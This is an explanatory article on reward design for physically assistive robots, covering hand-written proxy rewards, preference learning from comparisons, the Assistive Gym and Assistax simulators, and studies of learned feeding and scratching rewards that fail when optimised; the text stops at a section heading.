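# Reward Design for Assistive Robots: Task Metrics, User Preferences and User Needs

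## Reward functions and the people assistive robots serve

Physically assistive robots help disabled people by moving objects, touching the body or moving with it. An arm on a wheelchair lifts food to the mouth of someone who cannot raise a fork. A motorised walker steadies an older person who starts to tip over. Exoskeletons, powered frames that strap to the body, move the legs of people who have had a stroke or a spinal cord injury. Wheeled robots guide blind people through buildings or fetch a cup from the kitchen counter. Robots that only talk, give reminders or keep people company belong to a separate field, social assistance.

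The World Health Organization estimates that 1.3 billion people have a significant disability, and many of them have trouble with eating, washing, dressing or getting about. In *Physically Assistive Robots*, Nanavati, Ranganeni and Cakmak (2023) reviewed 87 papers that tested mobile robots or robot arms with people, leaving out prostheses and rehabilitation machines. Most of that work served people with motor impairments, people who are blind or have low vision, or older adults. It focused mainly on getting about, eating, and picking up and putting down objects. Dressing, bathing and managing medicines got much less attention, although many people need help with them.

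An engineer who wants a robot to do one of these jobs well has to define "well" in a form a computer can use, usually a number.

### From a score to a behaviour

Take the feeding arm. At any moment it is in some state: where the fork is, whether there is food on it, which way the user's head faces, as far as the cameras and sensors can tell. The robot takes an action, such as moving the fork two centimetres toward the mouth, and the action leads to a new state. A policy is the rule by which the robot chooses its next action from what it senses. A reward function is a rule that scores each moment of the robot's behaviour, and engineers train or tune the robot to maximise the total. (A cost function is the same thing with the sign reversed, so engineers minimise it.)

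In reinforcement learning, a robot learns by trial and error, often in simulation. The robot acts, the reward function scores the result, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that actions that led to high totals become more likely. The engineer doesn't have to specify how to hold a fork, for example, but training strengthens whatever raises the total, including behaviour the engineer never thought about. Many assistive devices don't learn this way. Instead, a clinician or an algorithm adjusts a few settings, such as when and how hard an exoskeleton pushes at the ankle, and keeps the ones that score best, so someone still has to decide what to score.

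The simplest approach is for an engineer to write the reward by hand, typically as a weighted sum that adds points for each bite delivered and subtracts points for spilling or pressing on the lips. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports that all eight teams of self-driving researchers who described their process had written a linear sum, then changed the weights or terms by trial and error until the driving looked satisfactory. The paper also suggests, based on informal conversations, that other fields may work the same way.

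Other rewards come from measuring the user's body. Exoskeleton researchers often estimate metabolic cost, the energy the body spends, from the wearer's breathing, and then search for settings that lower it. Human-in-the-loop optimisation adjusts a device while a person uses it, guided by that person's measurements or choices. Its advantage is that the score reflects the individual wearer rather than an average one, although that wearer may not care much about energy.

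The remaining source is what people express: their choices between behaviours, their remarks, or the position to which they turn a dial.

### Twenty bites in ten minutes

Suppose a feeding robot earns one point per bite and loses 0.1 points per minute. Behaviour A delivers 20 bites in 10 minutes and scores 20 − 1 = 19. Behaviour B delivers 15 bites in 20 minutes and scores 15 − 2 = 13. Training on this reward favours A. But the user is having dinner with her sister and wants to talk, so she prefers B, which offers a bite every 80 seconds instead of every 30.

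Reducing the time penalty does not solve the problem, because A still scores higher than B, 20 to 15, with no penalty. If each minute adds v points, B scores 15 + 20v and A scores 20 + 10v, so B scores higher only when v is above 0.5. The engineer therefore gives a full point per minute and trains the robot again. B now scores 35 and A scores 30, but the robot can score 65 by delivering five bites over an hour, a behaviour (C) that nobody had considered.

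| Behaviour | Bites | Minutes | Bites − 0.1 × minutes | Bites + 1 × minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 10 | 19 | 30 |
| B | 15 | 20 | 13 | 35 |
| C | 5 | 60 | −1 | 65 |

Both scores are proxy rewards, measurable scores that stand in for what the designer or the user cares about. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) distinguishes the proxy a designer writes from the true reward the designer intended, and treats the proxy only as evidence about the true reward. Its central assumption is that designers tend to write proxies that produce good behaviour in the setting where they train the robot. If so, a score that an engineer tuned on a volunteer eating alone in a laboratory deserves little trust at a family dinner.

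*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) sorts faulty proxies into three kinds. A proxy can include the right factors but weight them wrongly, as when a user cares about both food and speed but the reward overstates speed. It can measure the wrong thing, such as by rewarding a robot for minutes of conversation because the user enjoys talking. Or it can cover too narrow a domain. For example, a score that ends with the meal doesn't measure whether the user eats enough over a month.

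### Four things a reward might aim at

The dinner example runs together several things that "good feeding" could mean, and they need separating.

Task completion is easier to measure than users' preferences or needs. Engineers measure it from the outside with task metrics, such as food delivered, time taken or success rate. Nanavati, Ranganeni and Cakmak ask researchers to justify why such metrics match users' preferences, because earlier studies have found that they sometimes do not.

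A stated preference is the behaviour a person chooses, or says she likes best, from several options. In the example, it is the user's choice of B.

Comfort and sense of agency describe the user's experience during a task. Sense of agency is the feeling of being in control of one's own actions and their effects, and it can conflict directly with task completion. In *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025) had 24 people steer a robot arm toward objects with a joystick while a computer blended its own commands into theirs. As the computer's share grew, the arm's path tended to get shorter and people's ratings of their own control fell. The participants came from a university research pool, and the researchers warn against applying the result directly to disabled users, who may experience agency differently. They do cite a similar finding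 from an earlier three-week study of people with spinal cord injury, in which full autonomy took less effort but mean satisfaction was higher with manual control.

It also seems to matter who sets the robot's objective. Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving Sense of Agency*, asked 21 people to rate four kinds of household robot on a five-point agency scale. Using a statistical model, they estimated that, compared with a robot the user drives by remote control, agency was about 0.9 points lower for a robot that worked alone after the user had taught it, and about 1.9 points lower for one that worked alone on the manufacturer's program. The evidence is thin because the participants were young adults at a university who watched a video and read descriptions but never used the robots. If the result holds for disabled users, letting people shape the reward has value even when it doesn't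 improve the robot's behaviour.

A person's longer-term needs are what they require to live as they wish, including safety and recovery, whether or not they mention these when comparing robot behaviours. A robot that performs a stroke patient's arm exercise for her completes the task every time, and she may well like how easy it feels. But if her recovery depends on her own effort, the robot does not meet her most important need.

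Need is also the most dangerous of the four to put into a reward, because someone other than the user may end up defining it. Ghosh, Liedo and Riek (2024), in *The Problem of Ableist Paternalism in Assistive Robotics*, describe María, who lives alone after a stroke. Her son, worried about a second stroke, offers her a robot that would monitor her health and send him alerts. She does not want it because she wants to keep her independence. The robot in the story is a social one, but the same problem applies to a robot that holds a spoon or steers a wheelchair. Ghosh and colleagues call it robot-mediated paternalism when a robot takes part in an action meant to benefit a user who does not know its aim or does not want it. They do not think a user's refusal settles every case, and mention dementia, where carers may have to step in for safety. Still, if need means what a person requires to live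 *as they wish*, María's need includes her independence but not her son's peace of mind.

Inferring a need from a preference takes some interpretation, even when nobody disagrees. One user may ask for a slower robot because they have trouble moving out of its way, and another because they feel unsafe near it. They might need different robots, since a warning before each movement could be enough for the second user. *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (Shankar, Ding and Gao, 2026) takes the distinction between preferences and needs from occupational therapy, where clinicians ask why a person wants something before they change anything.

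### Learning a reward from comparisons

When a proxy is bad, the natural response is to ask the user. Few people can say how many points a minute of conversation is worth, but most can say which of two meals they liked better. Preference-based reward learning fits a reward function to a person's answers to such pairwise comparisons and then optimises it.

The usual link between answers and scores is the Bradley–Terry model. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets it out, each item has a hidden strength, and the choices people make are a noisy reflection of those strengths. If R(A) and R(B) are the rewards of two behaviours, the strengths are exp(R(A)) and exp(R(B)), and the probability that the person chooses A is A's share of the two:

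P(A over B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B))))

If two behaviours have equal rewards, the person would choose each 50% of the time. If their rewards differ by 1, the probability of choosing the one with the higher reward is 1 / (1 + 0.368), or about 73%. Under the hand-written feeding score, A's reward is 6 higher than B's, so the user would choose A more than 99% of the time, but she chooses B.

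Learning uses the formula in reverse, inferring rewards from choices. If she picks B in 73 of 100 comparisons, B's reward should be about 1 higher than A's. In practice the reward is a function with many adjustable parameters, often a neural network, and a computer tunes them to make the choices people made as probable as possible. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) describes this method for short segments of robot motion, where writing a moment-by-moment score from camera images would be hard. Many systems then repeat a cycle, as in *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026), of training the policy on the current reward, collecting judgements on the new behaviour and refitting the reward.

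The formula uses only differences between rewards, so the zero point is arbitrary. A more serious limitation is that the model treats inconsistency as noise. Suppose the user prefers A when she is late for an appointment and B when her sister visits. If half her comparisons come from each occasion and the reward function has no input for the occasion, the best fit gives A and B equal rewards. She then appears indifferent, although she has a firm preference on each occasion.

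Shankar and colleagues also consider a user who prefers a fast robot to a slow one and a silent robot to a talkative one, but strongly dislikes a robot that is both fast and silent because it startles her. They offer this as a reason to doubt that preferences form a consistent order, but the example is more of a problem for weighted sums than for Bradley–Terry itself. A reward function that adds points for speed to points for silence would rank the startling robot first. One that scores each combination separately could represent her preferences, though it would need more comparisons.

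A learned reward can also fit every answer a user gives and still be a poor objective. The score that gave one point per bite and one per minute correctly predicts that the user prefers B to A. If she never saw behaviour C, her answers provide no evidence against the score. This is called reward misidentification, and experiments with simulated feeding and scratching robots have measured how bad the results can be.

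### Whose preferences the studies record

All of this assumes that the person answering will live with the robot, which is often not the case. Half of the 87 papers in Nanavati, Ranganeni and Cakmak's review had no disabled participants. Early design studies nearly always included them, but only 14 papers contained such a study, and the gap arose at the testing stage. Some teams described tests on nondisabled participants as preliminary, but the reviewers found only a few follow-ups with disabled people. Other teams simulated disability with blindfolds or braces.

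Reviews of narrower fields give similar or worse figures. *A scoping review of gaze and eye tracking-based control methods* (Fischer-Janzen, Wendt and Van Laerhoven, 2024) lists 39 publications on robot arms steered with the eyes, a method meant for people with very little other movement. Six had disabled participants, and eleven listed no participants. *State-of-the-Art Knee Exoskeleton for Gait Assistance and Rehabilitation* (Karibzhanova, Niyetkaliyev and colleagues, 2026) covers 32 knee-exoskeleton studies, of which 22 tested healthy adults, in several cases just one, and eight tested clinical groups. *Assessing Transparency of Robots, Exoskeletons, and Assistive Devices*, which reviews how well devices avoid hindering the wearer's own movement, includes no study of a clinical population, though some of the devices were for rehabilitation. *Not Only WEIRD but "Uncanny"?* (2023) covers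 827 studies from across human-robot interaction, of which 18.1% reported anything about participants' disability status.

Preferences shift with impairment, so reward weights that suit a nondisabled student may be wrong for the user in ways that more data from students will not reveal. Nanavati, Ranganeni and Cakmak cite work in which the support people wanted from a robotic walker depended on their level of motor impairment, and feeding studies in which preferred bite size, timing and speed varied with impairment and with the company at the meal.

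The shortage of disabled participants has mostly practical causes. Nanavati, Pascher and colleagues (2024), in *Multiple Ways of Working with Users to Develop Physically Assistive Robots*, point out that researchers tend to recruit on campus, where disabled people are under-represented because of barriers to college. Getting to a laboratory can mean booking a carer and a vehicle and rescheduling meals and medicines, and payment for the session seldom covers that effort. Studies therefore take longer, which conflicts with publication schedules. Eligibility rules reduce the number of participants further. In *Clinical Application of Wearable Devices in Stroke Rehabilitation*, recruitment rates range from 100% down to 5.8%, the lowest from a study that enrolled 41 of the 707 people screened.

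The same 2024 paper by Nanavati and colleagues describes ways around some of these difficulties. Ten people with motor impairments remotely operated a robot to do kitchen tasks. A booth at a rehabilitation trade fair drew 24 participants in four days. Another team took its robot into one man's home for repeated week-long stays and asked him what he wanted it to do. He wanted to play with his granddaughter, who had barely acknowledged him. After three play sessions with the robot, he had a relationship with her.

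## Assistive Gym: a hand-written reward for care tasks

Reinforcement learning takes thousands of attempts, many of them bad, so researchers often start training care robots on a simulated person. *Assistive Gym* (Erickson, Gangaram and colleagues, 2019) introduced a free simulator for this purpose, with four commercial robots and six tasks: feeding, giving a drink, scratching an itch, washing an arm in bed, pulling the sleeve of a hospital gown onto an arm, and lifting a dangling arm back onto a bed. Small spheres represent food and water. In the washing task, the robot has to wipe off markers spaced 3 cm apart along the arm.

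The simulated person has the body of an average man or woman and one of three randomly chosen impairments: a tremor, weak joints or a limited range of movement. Weak joints have between 25% and 100% of the default strength.

### The seven penalties

Ten times a second, the robot receives a score with two parts:

reward = task reward + preference reward

The task reward increases with progress, such as bringing the spoon closer to the mouth and getting food into the mouth. The preference reward subtracts a weighted sum of seven costs from the total.

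| Cost | Weight |
|---|---|
| Speed of the robot's hand | 0.25 |
| Force on the body away from the target | 0.01 |
| Force above 10 N near the target | 0.05 |
| Food or water spilled on the person | 1.0 |
| Food or water entering the mouth at high speed | 1.0 |
| Force from clothing on the body | 0.01 |
| High pressure from large tools | 0.01 |

Each task switches on the costs relevant to it, but the weights are the same for all six tasks. Erickson and colleagues chose both the costs and the weights. They argue from earlier research that people's preferences matter in care and offer the seven costs as a baseline for others to build on, but the paper describes no survey or user study behind the weights. So the "preference" in the name is a designer's guess at what people would dislike, and it is a proxy like any other hand-written reward.

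### What the weights trade against each other

The reward adds the costs together, so their weights determine how much each one matters relative to the others. The speed cost is the sum of the speeds of the robot's left and right hands, and for a robot with one arm the formula counts the same hand twice. A single arm moving at 0.5 m/s therefore has a speed cost of 1.0, which, at a weight of 0.25, reduces the reward by 0.25 points per time step. Force applied away from the target reduces the reward by 0.01 points per newton, so 25 N, roughly the weight of a 2.5 kg bag of flour, has the same effect. If each spilled particle counts as one, a single drop of water on the chin reduces the reward as much as 100 N of misplaced force for a tenth of a second.

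It seems unlikely that many users would accept these rates, though nobody asked them.

The paper describes each force cost in a phrase and leaves the full equations to the source code. *Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Assisted Tasks* (Civit Bertran, 2020), a master's thesis that used the simulator, describes the washing task in more detail. In its account, the misplaced-force cost covers contact by any part of the robot other than the washing tool. The high-force cost is zero up to 10 N, and above that it applies to the whole force, not just the excess. A press of 9.9 N therefore has no penalty, while a press of 10.1 N lowers the reward by about 0.5 points per time step. The thesis also appears to count speed only once. If so, a speed of 0.5 m/s lowers the reward by 0.125 points, as much as 12.5 N of misplaced force instead of 25 N. That is still a lot of force for a robot's forearm to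 put on someone.

The speed cost also does not discourage speed. Suppose a one-armed robot has to move a spoon one metre. At 0.5 m/s the trip takes 20 time steps and the cost is 20 × 0.25 = 5 points. At 0.25 m/s the cost per step is half as much, but there are 40 steps, so the total is again 5 points. Apart from the small discount that training algorithms usually apply to later scores, the total depends on the distance the hand travels, not its speed. The task reward is higher when the robot is near its target, which favours arriving early. Erickson and colleagues mention slow movement as something a person may prefer, but this term does little to produce it. Squaring the speed would work better, because halving the speed would then halve the cost of the trip.

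### Training and results

The team trained a separate policy for each pairing of robot and task, 24 in all, with proximal policy optimisation, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that changes the policy in small steps. Each policy trained on 50,000 attempts of 20 seconds, more than eleven days of simulated care. They trained each policy three times from different random starting points, kept the run with the highest reward and tested it on 100 new attempts.

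Assistive Gym measures success separately from reward. A follow-up study, *Assistive VR Gym* (Erickson, Gu and Kemp, 2020), gives the success thresholds for the four tasks it reused. The table lists these thresholds with the 2019 paper's success rates for the robot that earned the highest reward on each task. In the first set of tests the simulated person tried to hold still, and in the second the person moved.

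| Task | What counts as success | Still person | Moving person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeding | 75% of the food reaches the mouth | 88% | 99% |
| Drinking | 75% of the water reaches the mouth | 72% | 79% |
| Itch scratching | 25 scratching motions near the itch | 54% | 68% |
| Bed bathing | 30% of the markers wiped off the arm | 24% | 81% |
| Dressing | – | 26% | 89% |
| Arm lifting | – | 8% | not tested |

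None of the four success thresholds involves the seven costs. A feeding attempt counts as a success if enough food arrives, even when the robot has pressed too hard or tipped the food in too fast. A bath can count as a success with 70% of the markers still on the arm. The feeding task covers a single spoonful, so its success rate doesn't measure whether the robot would wait for someone to swallow, or the pace of a meal.

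Arm lifting had the worst results, with all four robots averaging rewards between −162 and −228. The trained policies often lifted the arm with the thin edge of the scooping tool, which concentrates the force on a narrow strip of skin. The reward already penalises high pressure, which lowered these scores, but the training algorithm failed to find a better way of lifting. In the dinner example, by contrast, the robot maximises its reward and the reward itself is at fault. The two failures can look identical to someone watching the robot. A researcher can tell them apart by manually steering the simulated robot through a gentle lift and computing the reward. If the gentle lift scores higher than the trained policy, the training algorithm is at fault, and changing the reward's weights may not help much.

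### A simulated person who wants what the robot wants

A real person getting help with an itch would probably turn their arm to expose the itchy spot. To model this, Erickson and colleagues trained two policies together, one for the robot and one that moved the simulated person's arm or head. They gave the person just enough strength to lift against gravity. Success rose in all five tasks they tested, by an average of 30.4 percentage points, with the largest gains in dressing and bathing. They left out the arm-lifting task because a person who can move could often lift the arm without help.

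The comparison is slightly imprecise because the best robot changed between the two sets of tests in every task except scratching. Some robots also got worse, such as Baxter, whose average reward for scratching fell from 225 to 83.

The simulated person and the robot maximise the same reward, including the seven costs, so they cannot disagree about the goal. The person never turns away from the spoon because she is full, and never wants to hold the cup herself. Erickson and colleagues justify the assumption by saying that people will cooperate because they benefit directly from the help. That is reasonable for scratching an itch but less convincing for a bath, which someone may want later or from a different carer.

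The shared reward also has no penalty for the user's effort. A policy scores the same whether it brings the washcloth to a weak person or leaves her to do most of the reaching, and the higher success rates do not measure how much of the work moved from the robot to the person. For someone who tires quickly, that amount may determine whether the robot is useful.

Cooperation did not make the touch gentler either. Civit Bertran measured the forces in the washing task with the Sawyer robot. With a still person and a straight arm, the force averaged 2.3 N and never exceeded 4.1 N. When the person and the robot trained together, success was far higher, but the force peaked at about 20 N, twice the limit in the reward. When the person kept still with a bent elbow, the force reached 16 N and the robot's arm trembled at some points, which the thesis suggests could make a user feel insecure.

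### Real people meet the policies

The policies had only interacted with simulated people, so the follow-up study, *Assistive VR Gym*, tested them with real people in virtual reality. Participants wore a headset, held a controller in each hand, and sat in a real wheelchair or lay on a real hospital bed while a virtual robot tried to help them. The headset and controllers moved the simulated body to match theirs.

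In initial trials with laboratory members, the robots often failed to approach the person in the washing and scratching tasks. The team traced much of the problem to the simulated people used in training, because height did not vary among the men or among the women, and none of them bent at the waist. The researchers therefore varied torso height over a 20 cm range, tilted the waist by up to 10 degrees in each direction, and trained revised policies with the same reward.

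Eight nondisabled people aged 19 to 24 then tried both sets on four tasks with two robots. The PR2 is a large two-armed robot on wheels, and the Jaco is a single arm mounted beside the user.

| Task | PR2, original | PR2, revised | Jaco, original | Jaco, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feeding | 100% | 100% | 63% | 45% |
| Drinking | 75% | 75% | 0% | 42% |
| Itch scratching | 25% | 45% | 0% | 62% |
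| Bed bathing | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 50% | 55% | 16% | 37% |

With simulated people, the original policies had averaged 46% on both robots. With real people, the Jaco's success rate fell by about two-thirds, while the PR2's stayed about the same. The original and revised policies had earned similar rewards and success rates in simulation, so those results did not indicate which set would work on real people. *Inverse Reward Design* identifies the same problem, except that here the unfamiliar part of the setting was the user's body.

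Participants' opinions improved along with the robots' performance. On a seven-point scale, they tended to disagree that the original policies had helped them and to agree that the revised ones had. Their ratings of comfort and safety also rose. They rated the original washing policies 1.2 for success, close to the lowest possible score.

With eight people and one attempt each, a success rate should be a multiple of 12.5%. The revised figures of 45% and 42% are not, so the study may have counted success in some other way. A more basic limit is that participants could see the robot touch them but could not feel it, so their comfort ratings cannot show whether 10 N is a sensible threshold, or whether 25 N on the chest is as bad as a fast-moving arm. None of the participants had any of the three impairments modeled in the simulator.

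### Weights that differ between tasks and users

Other teams have learned rewards from people's comparisons in the same simulator. A smaller change is to keep a designer's list of penalties and find better weights for them.

Assistive Gym's weights are hard to choose because a single set has to suit both washing and feeding. In independent reward design, the designer writes a separate reward for each environment, tuning it only until the robot behaves well there, and an algorithm then looks for one reward that is consistent with all of them. For example, if any speed weight between 0.2 and 1 gives a good bath and any between 0.05 and 0.4 gives good feeding, a designer could write 0.8 for bathing and 0.1 for feeding, and a shared weight of 0.3 would still work for both. The method reduces tuning, but the designer still decides what a good bath is, and the user has a say only if the designer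 asks.

*Learning Human-Aware Robot Policies for Adaptive Assistance* (Qin, Ban et al., 2024) drops the assumption that the robot knows the person's reward. The simulated person maximises a task reward plus a preference reward, while the robot starts with only the task reward and has to infer the person's preferences from their interaction. The paper keeps three of the costs, for spills, misplaced force and high force, and gives four simulated users different weights on them. The weight on high force ranges from 0.005, for a user who mainly minds spills, to 5, for one who wants hardly any force. Assistive Gym's weight of 0.05 is near the bottom of that range.

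Qin and colleagues added two parts to the robot's software. One predicts the person's next movements from recent ones, so that the arm can move with them. The other estimates the person's preference weights. It favours weights that would give recent attempts a high score, then blends the result with its earlier estimate. The robot adds the estimated preference reward to its own reward only once it succeeds often enough at the task.

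In the feeding task, the person's reward averaged 109.1 across the four users when the robot had neither movement prediction nor estimated weights. Prediction alone raised this to 118.2, and adding the estimated weights raised it only to 118.7, so most of the gain in total reward came from prediction. The estimated weights did reduce the spill penalty from 2.9 to 0.7 and the high-force penalty from 4.6 to 0.3. For the robot with neither part, the paper gives a high-force penalty of 4.6 in one table and 18.6 in another, so it is hard to say how much the full system improved on it. In bed bathing, success rose from 15% to 60%.

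The weak point is the assumption that recent attempts reveal what the person wants. A simulated user who can move only her head cannot stop a robot arm from leaning on her chest. If the recent attempts all include some leaning, the estimation rule will tend to favour weights that barely penalise it, and those weights will reflect the robot's habits instead of her wishes. The simulated users' preferences also had exactly the form the robot was designed to estimate, with three costs and a weight on each, which leaves out preferences such as wanting time to chat between bites.

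People's wishes can also change while the robot is working. *DynaMITE-RL* (Liang, Tennenholtz and colleagues, 2024) includes a simulated scratching task in which the itch moves from time to time without the robot being told. An earlier method that assumes one fixed goal can get stuck. In a simple grid game, it stayed at the first goal after the goal had moved. *DynaMITE-RL* divides each attempt into sessions, during which the hidden goal stays the same, and trains the robot to estimate both the current goal and whether a new session has begun. Liang and colleagues report better results than earlier methods across their test environments. Their robot is uncertain about what the person wants done, while the robot in Qin and colleagues' work was uncertain about how the person wanted it done.

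### Assistax: a preferred range instead of a penalty

The preference reward in Assistive Gym is always higher for lower speed and force, but a scratch that is too light does not relieve an itch. *Assistax* (Hinckeldey, Fosong and colleagues, 2025) is a newer simulator in which each person has preferred ranges of force and speed and dislikes being poked with repeated new contacts. Its five tasks are scratching, tooth brushing, feeding, bathing and arm lifting.

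For force and speed, the preference score of a value x is

score(x) = 1 if x lies inside the range, and otherwise exp(−(x − c)² / (2w²))

where c is the middle of the range and w is half its width. The default range for force is 1.5 to 3.5 N, so c is 2.5 and w is 1. A touch of 3 N scores 1. Just above 3.5 N the score drops abruptly to 0.61, and at 5 N it is 0.04. The default range for speed is 0.06 to 0.14 m/s, and a robot that stands still gets a speed score of 0.04 as well. This formula does reward a particular pace, which Assistive Gym's speed cost does not.

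The formula has a drawback at dangerous forces, because it gives both 20 N and 200 N a score of practically zero. The bathing task rewards wiping at any contact force above zero, so neither part of the score favors the smaller force. In Assistive Gym, the high-force penalty keeps growing with the force. A designer could combine the two approaches by rewarding forces in the range people like and steeply penalizing forces above it.

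Hinckeldey and colleagues also give preferences a much larger share of the total. They put it at 40–50% of the maximum reward, but by the maximum scores they list, preferences make up half of the combined total in scratching and bathing and about 29% in the other three tasks.

The robot in Assistax receives the ranges and weights that describe a person's preferences as input, but it still has trouble with people it has not trained with. The team trained 630 simulated people for each task, with different preferences and impairments, then trained a robot with five of them and tested it on the other 625. Performance dropped sharply, almost entirely in the part of the reward that scores preferences. The test was deliberately hard, because the five training partners were those who cared most about speed, and the robot did poorly with people who cared about force. The drop was considerably smaller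 when the researchers used more partners or chose them at random.

If that carries over to real robots, asking each user what they like will not be enough, and training will also need to include people with a wide range of preferences. Assistax makes such training faster, with a typical run taking about 20 minutes, compared with roughly eight hours in Assistive Gym. It is faster partly because it leaves out soft materials such as cloth, which is presumably why it has no dressing task. As in Assistive Gym, the simulated person shares the robot's reward during training.

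### From spoken wishes to reward code

Someone still has to set the ranges and weights, and few people could state their preferred scratching force in newtons, though they could say "a bit harder" or "not so fast". Because language models can write code, researchers have begun to study how to turn such remarks into rewards. *ROSETTA* (Srivastava, Wang and colleagues) aims to construct reward code from a person's comments, in any wording, about how a robot should behave. It concerns robots that handle objects in general, not robots that touch people.

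Turning a user's request into a reward would be difficult in care tasks. When a user says "slower, please", the obvious response is to add a penalty proportional to speed. Assistive Gym uses the same penalty, but added up over time, it penalizes distance. The arm would take a shorter path at the same pace, and the user would have to notice and ask again.

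## Simulated feeding and scratching: learned rewards that fail when optimised

Learning a reward from comparisons removes the need to translate words into code, but the learned reward is hard to check because nobody can look up what the user values. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* by replacing the user with a program whose reward they knew. They used the feeding and scratching tasks from Assistive Gym and a few standard test problems for learning algorithms.

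### A user with a known reward

The known, or "true", reward is the hand-written one that comes with the simulator. Its weights are a designer's guess, but that doesn't matter here because the experiment tests whether a computer can recover a reward from comparisons, and any known reward works for that.

The team first trained a policy on the true reward until it did the task well. They then had it repeat the task with a share of its actions replaced by random ones, from 0% to 100% in steps of 20 percentage points. The attempts ranged from competent feeding to flailing. The 324 attempts form 324 × 323 / 2 = 52,326 possible pairs, and in each pair the computer marked the attempt with the higher true reward as preferred.

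Next they fitted a neural network to these answers using the Bradley–Terry model. At each moment of a feeding attempt, the network takes in 40 numbers, including the spoon's position, the robot's joint angles and the amount of food in the mouth, and returns a score. They tested it on 1,770 pairs drawn from 60 attempts it had not seen. They then trained a new policy on the network's scores alone and measured its performance under the true reward. For comparison, they trained another policy on the true reward for just as long.

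| Task | Accuracy on unseen pairs | Policy trained on | Success | Score under true reward | Score under learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feeding | 97.6% | learned reward | 60% | −27 | 277 |
| Feeding | – | true reward | 99% | 129 | 124 |
| Scratching | 92.8% | learned reward | 1% | −47 | 16.6 |
| Scratching | – | true reward | 97% | 248 | 10.3 |

The last column matters most. In Assistive Gym's arm-lifting task the training algorithm was at fault, but here it optimised the learned reward as intended. It found a feeding policy that scores 277 under that reward, more than twice the 124 that competent feeding earns. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a gap of 153 points implies a near-certain prediction that the user would prefer the bad policy. Training for longer would not help, because the policy already scores far above competent feeding. Feeding and scratching are both clear cases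 of reward misidentification.

More data helped feeding but not scratching. The feeding policy succeeded in 6% of attempts with 780 comparisons, 44% with 7,140 and 60% with 52,326. Scratching success never exceeded about 1%. Accuracy is a poor guide to these differences, since the medium and large feeding sets gave accuracies of 96.0% and 97.6%, which most engineers would treat as much the same.

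### Five centimetres behind the mouth

In nearly all the feeding attempts, the spoon approached from in front of the face, so the comparisons contained very little information about the space behind the mouth. The network received the gap between spoon and mouth as a signed number along each axis. The true reward depends on the distance, which is never negative, but the network learned a reward based on the signed gap.

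Suppose the spoon's position along a line straight out from the face is positive in front of the mouth and negative behind it, and the reward falls by one point per centimetre.

| Spoon | Position (cm) | Reward using distance | Reward using signed position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cm in front | 10 | −10 | −10 |
| 5 cm in front | 5 | −5 | −5 |
| Touching the mouth | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 cm behind | −5 | −5 | 5 |
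| 10 cm behind | −10 | −10 | 10 |

The two rewards agree on the first three rows, so comparing attempts that stay in front of the face cannot distinguish them. The test and training pairs came from the same kind of attempt, so the mistake barely affected the accuracy figure. But a policy trained on the second reward gets a higher reward by pushing the spoon past the mouth, and it earns that bonus at every time step. So the robot moved the spoon toward the head and even behind it.

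The real network also received the amount of food in the mouth as an input, which is presumably why the robot still fed the person in 60% of attempts.

The learned reward for scratching had a similar flaw. It gave too much weight to the movement of two joints in the robot's arm, so the robot kept the tool near the itch while turning the last part of its arm in a circle.

### Accuracy in the wrong place

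A learned reward does the most damage when it overvalues a behaviour, because training steers the policy toward that behaviour, however rare it was in the comparisons. The policy then spends its time in situations for which the network had almost no data. The optimisation itself thus causes distribution shift, a gap between the situations in the training data and those a system later meets. Undervaluing a behaviour often does little harm, because the policy avoids it.

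Tien and colleagues measured the effect with a published distance between reward functions. The distance is zero when two rewards are equivalent for training, and it depends on the situations used for the comparison. They learned one feeding reward from perfectly consistent answers and another from answers with some randomness. On the training data, the reward from partly random answers was closer to the true reward (0.136 against 0.165). It was further away in the situations that the trained policies later visited (0.164 against 0.130), so an engineer who could check only the training data would have picked the wrong reward.

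### What made the learned rewards worse

In the feeding task, 21 of the 40 inputs do not affect the true reward, including the joint angles and the tilt of the spoon. Removing irrelevant features like these generally improved behaviour in the other tasks, but it did not help in feeding, where the main error involved the distance between spoon and mouth, which does affect the true reward.

Tien and colleagues also simulated four imperfect users. One answered with the randomness of the Bradley–Terry model, one gave more weight to the end of an attempt, one skipped pairs in which both attempts were poor, and one gave the wrong answer 10% of the time. Accuracy stayed high while behaviour became much worse. Accuracy with the random and skipping users was at least as high as with a perfect user, and in one test the random user mislabelled fewer than 3% of pairs. In a care setting, someone shown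 two unpleasant attempts may well decline to choose, and the robot then learns less about what makes an attempt unpleasant.

Hidden features did more damage. When the reward network had no information about where the food was, the policy trained on its reward brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food on the way, and it succeeded in 4% of attempts. A policy that lacked the same information but trained on the true reward succeeded in 99%. The robot could therefore feed someone well without sensing the food, as long as the reward took the food into account. The learned reward couldn't, because the user's choices depended on something missing from its inputs. A real feeding arm would have the same problem if its reward had no input for whether the user managed to swallow.

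In that test, a learned reward with the food visible gave 97% success, compared with 60% in the main results. The paper does not explain the difference. A larger network is a plausible cause, since feeding with the full set of comparisons was the only case in which behaviour improved steadily as the network grew. If so, the feeding failure was avoidable, but the accuracy figure would have been little help in avoiding it. Elsewhere in the study, a larger network matched the true reward better on the training data but worse in the situations the policy later visited.

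More data, larger networks, perfect answers and the removal of irrelevant features did not fix the scratching task. The true reward counts a scratch only if the tool touches the skin near the itch, at a point some way from the last contact, without too much force. The network had all the inputs needed to work this out, but its score changed with each one at a nearly constant rate, regardless of the others' values. When the researchers added one input, "scratched", which recorded whether a proper scratch had just happened, performance rose sharply.

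The fix works, but the designer again has to define a scratch before the robot can learn how someone likes to be scratched. Under this definition, firm pressure in one spot would not count as a scratch, even if that is what the person wants.

### Keeping the policy close to its data

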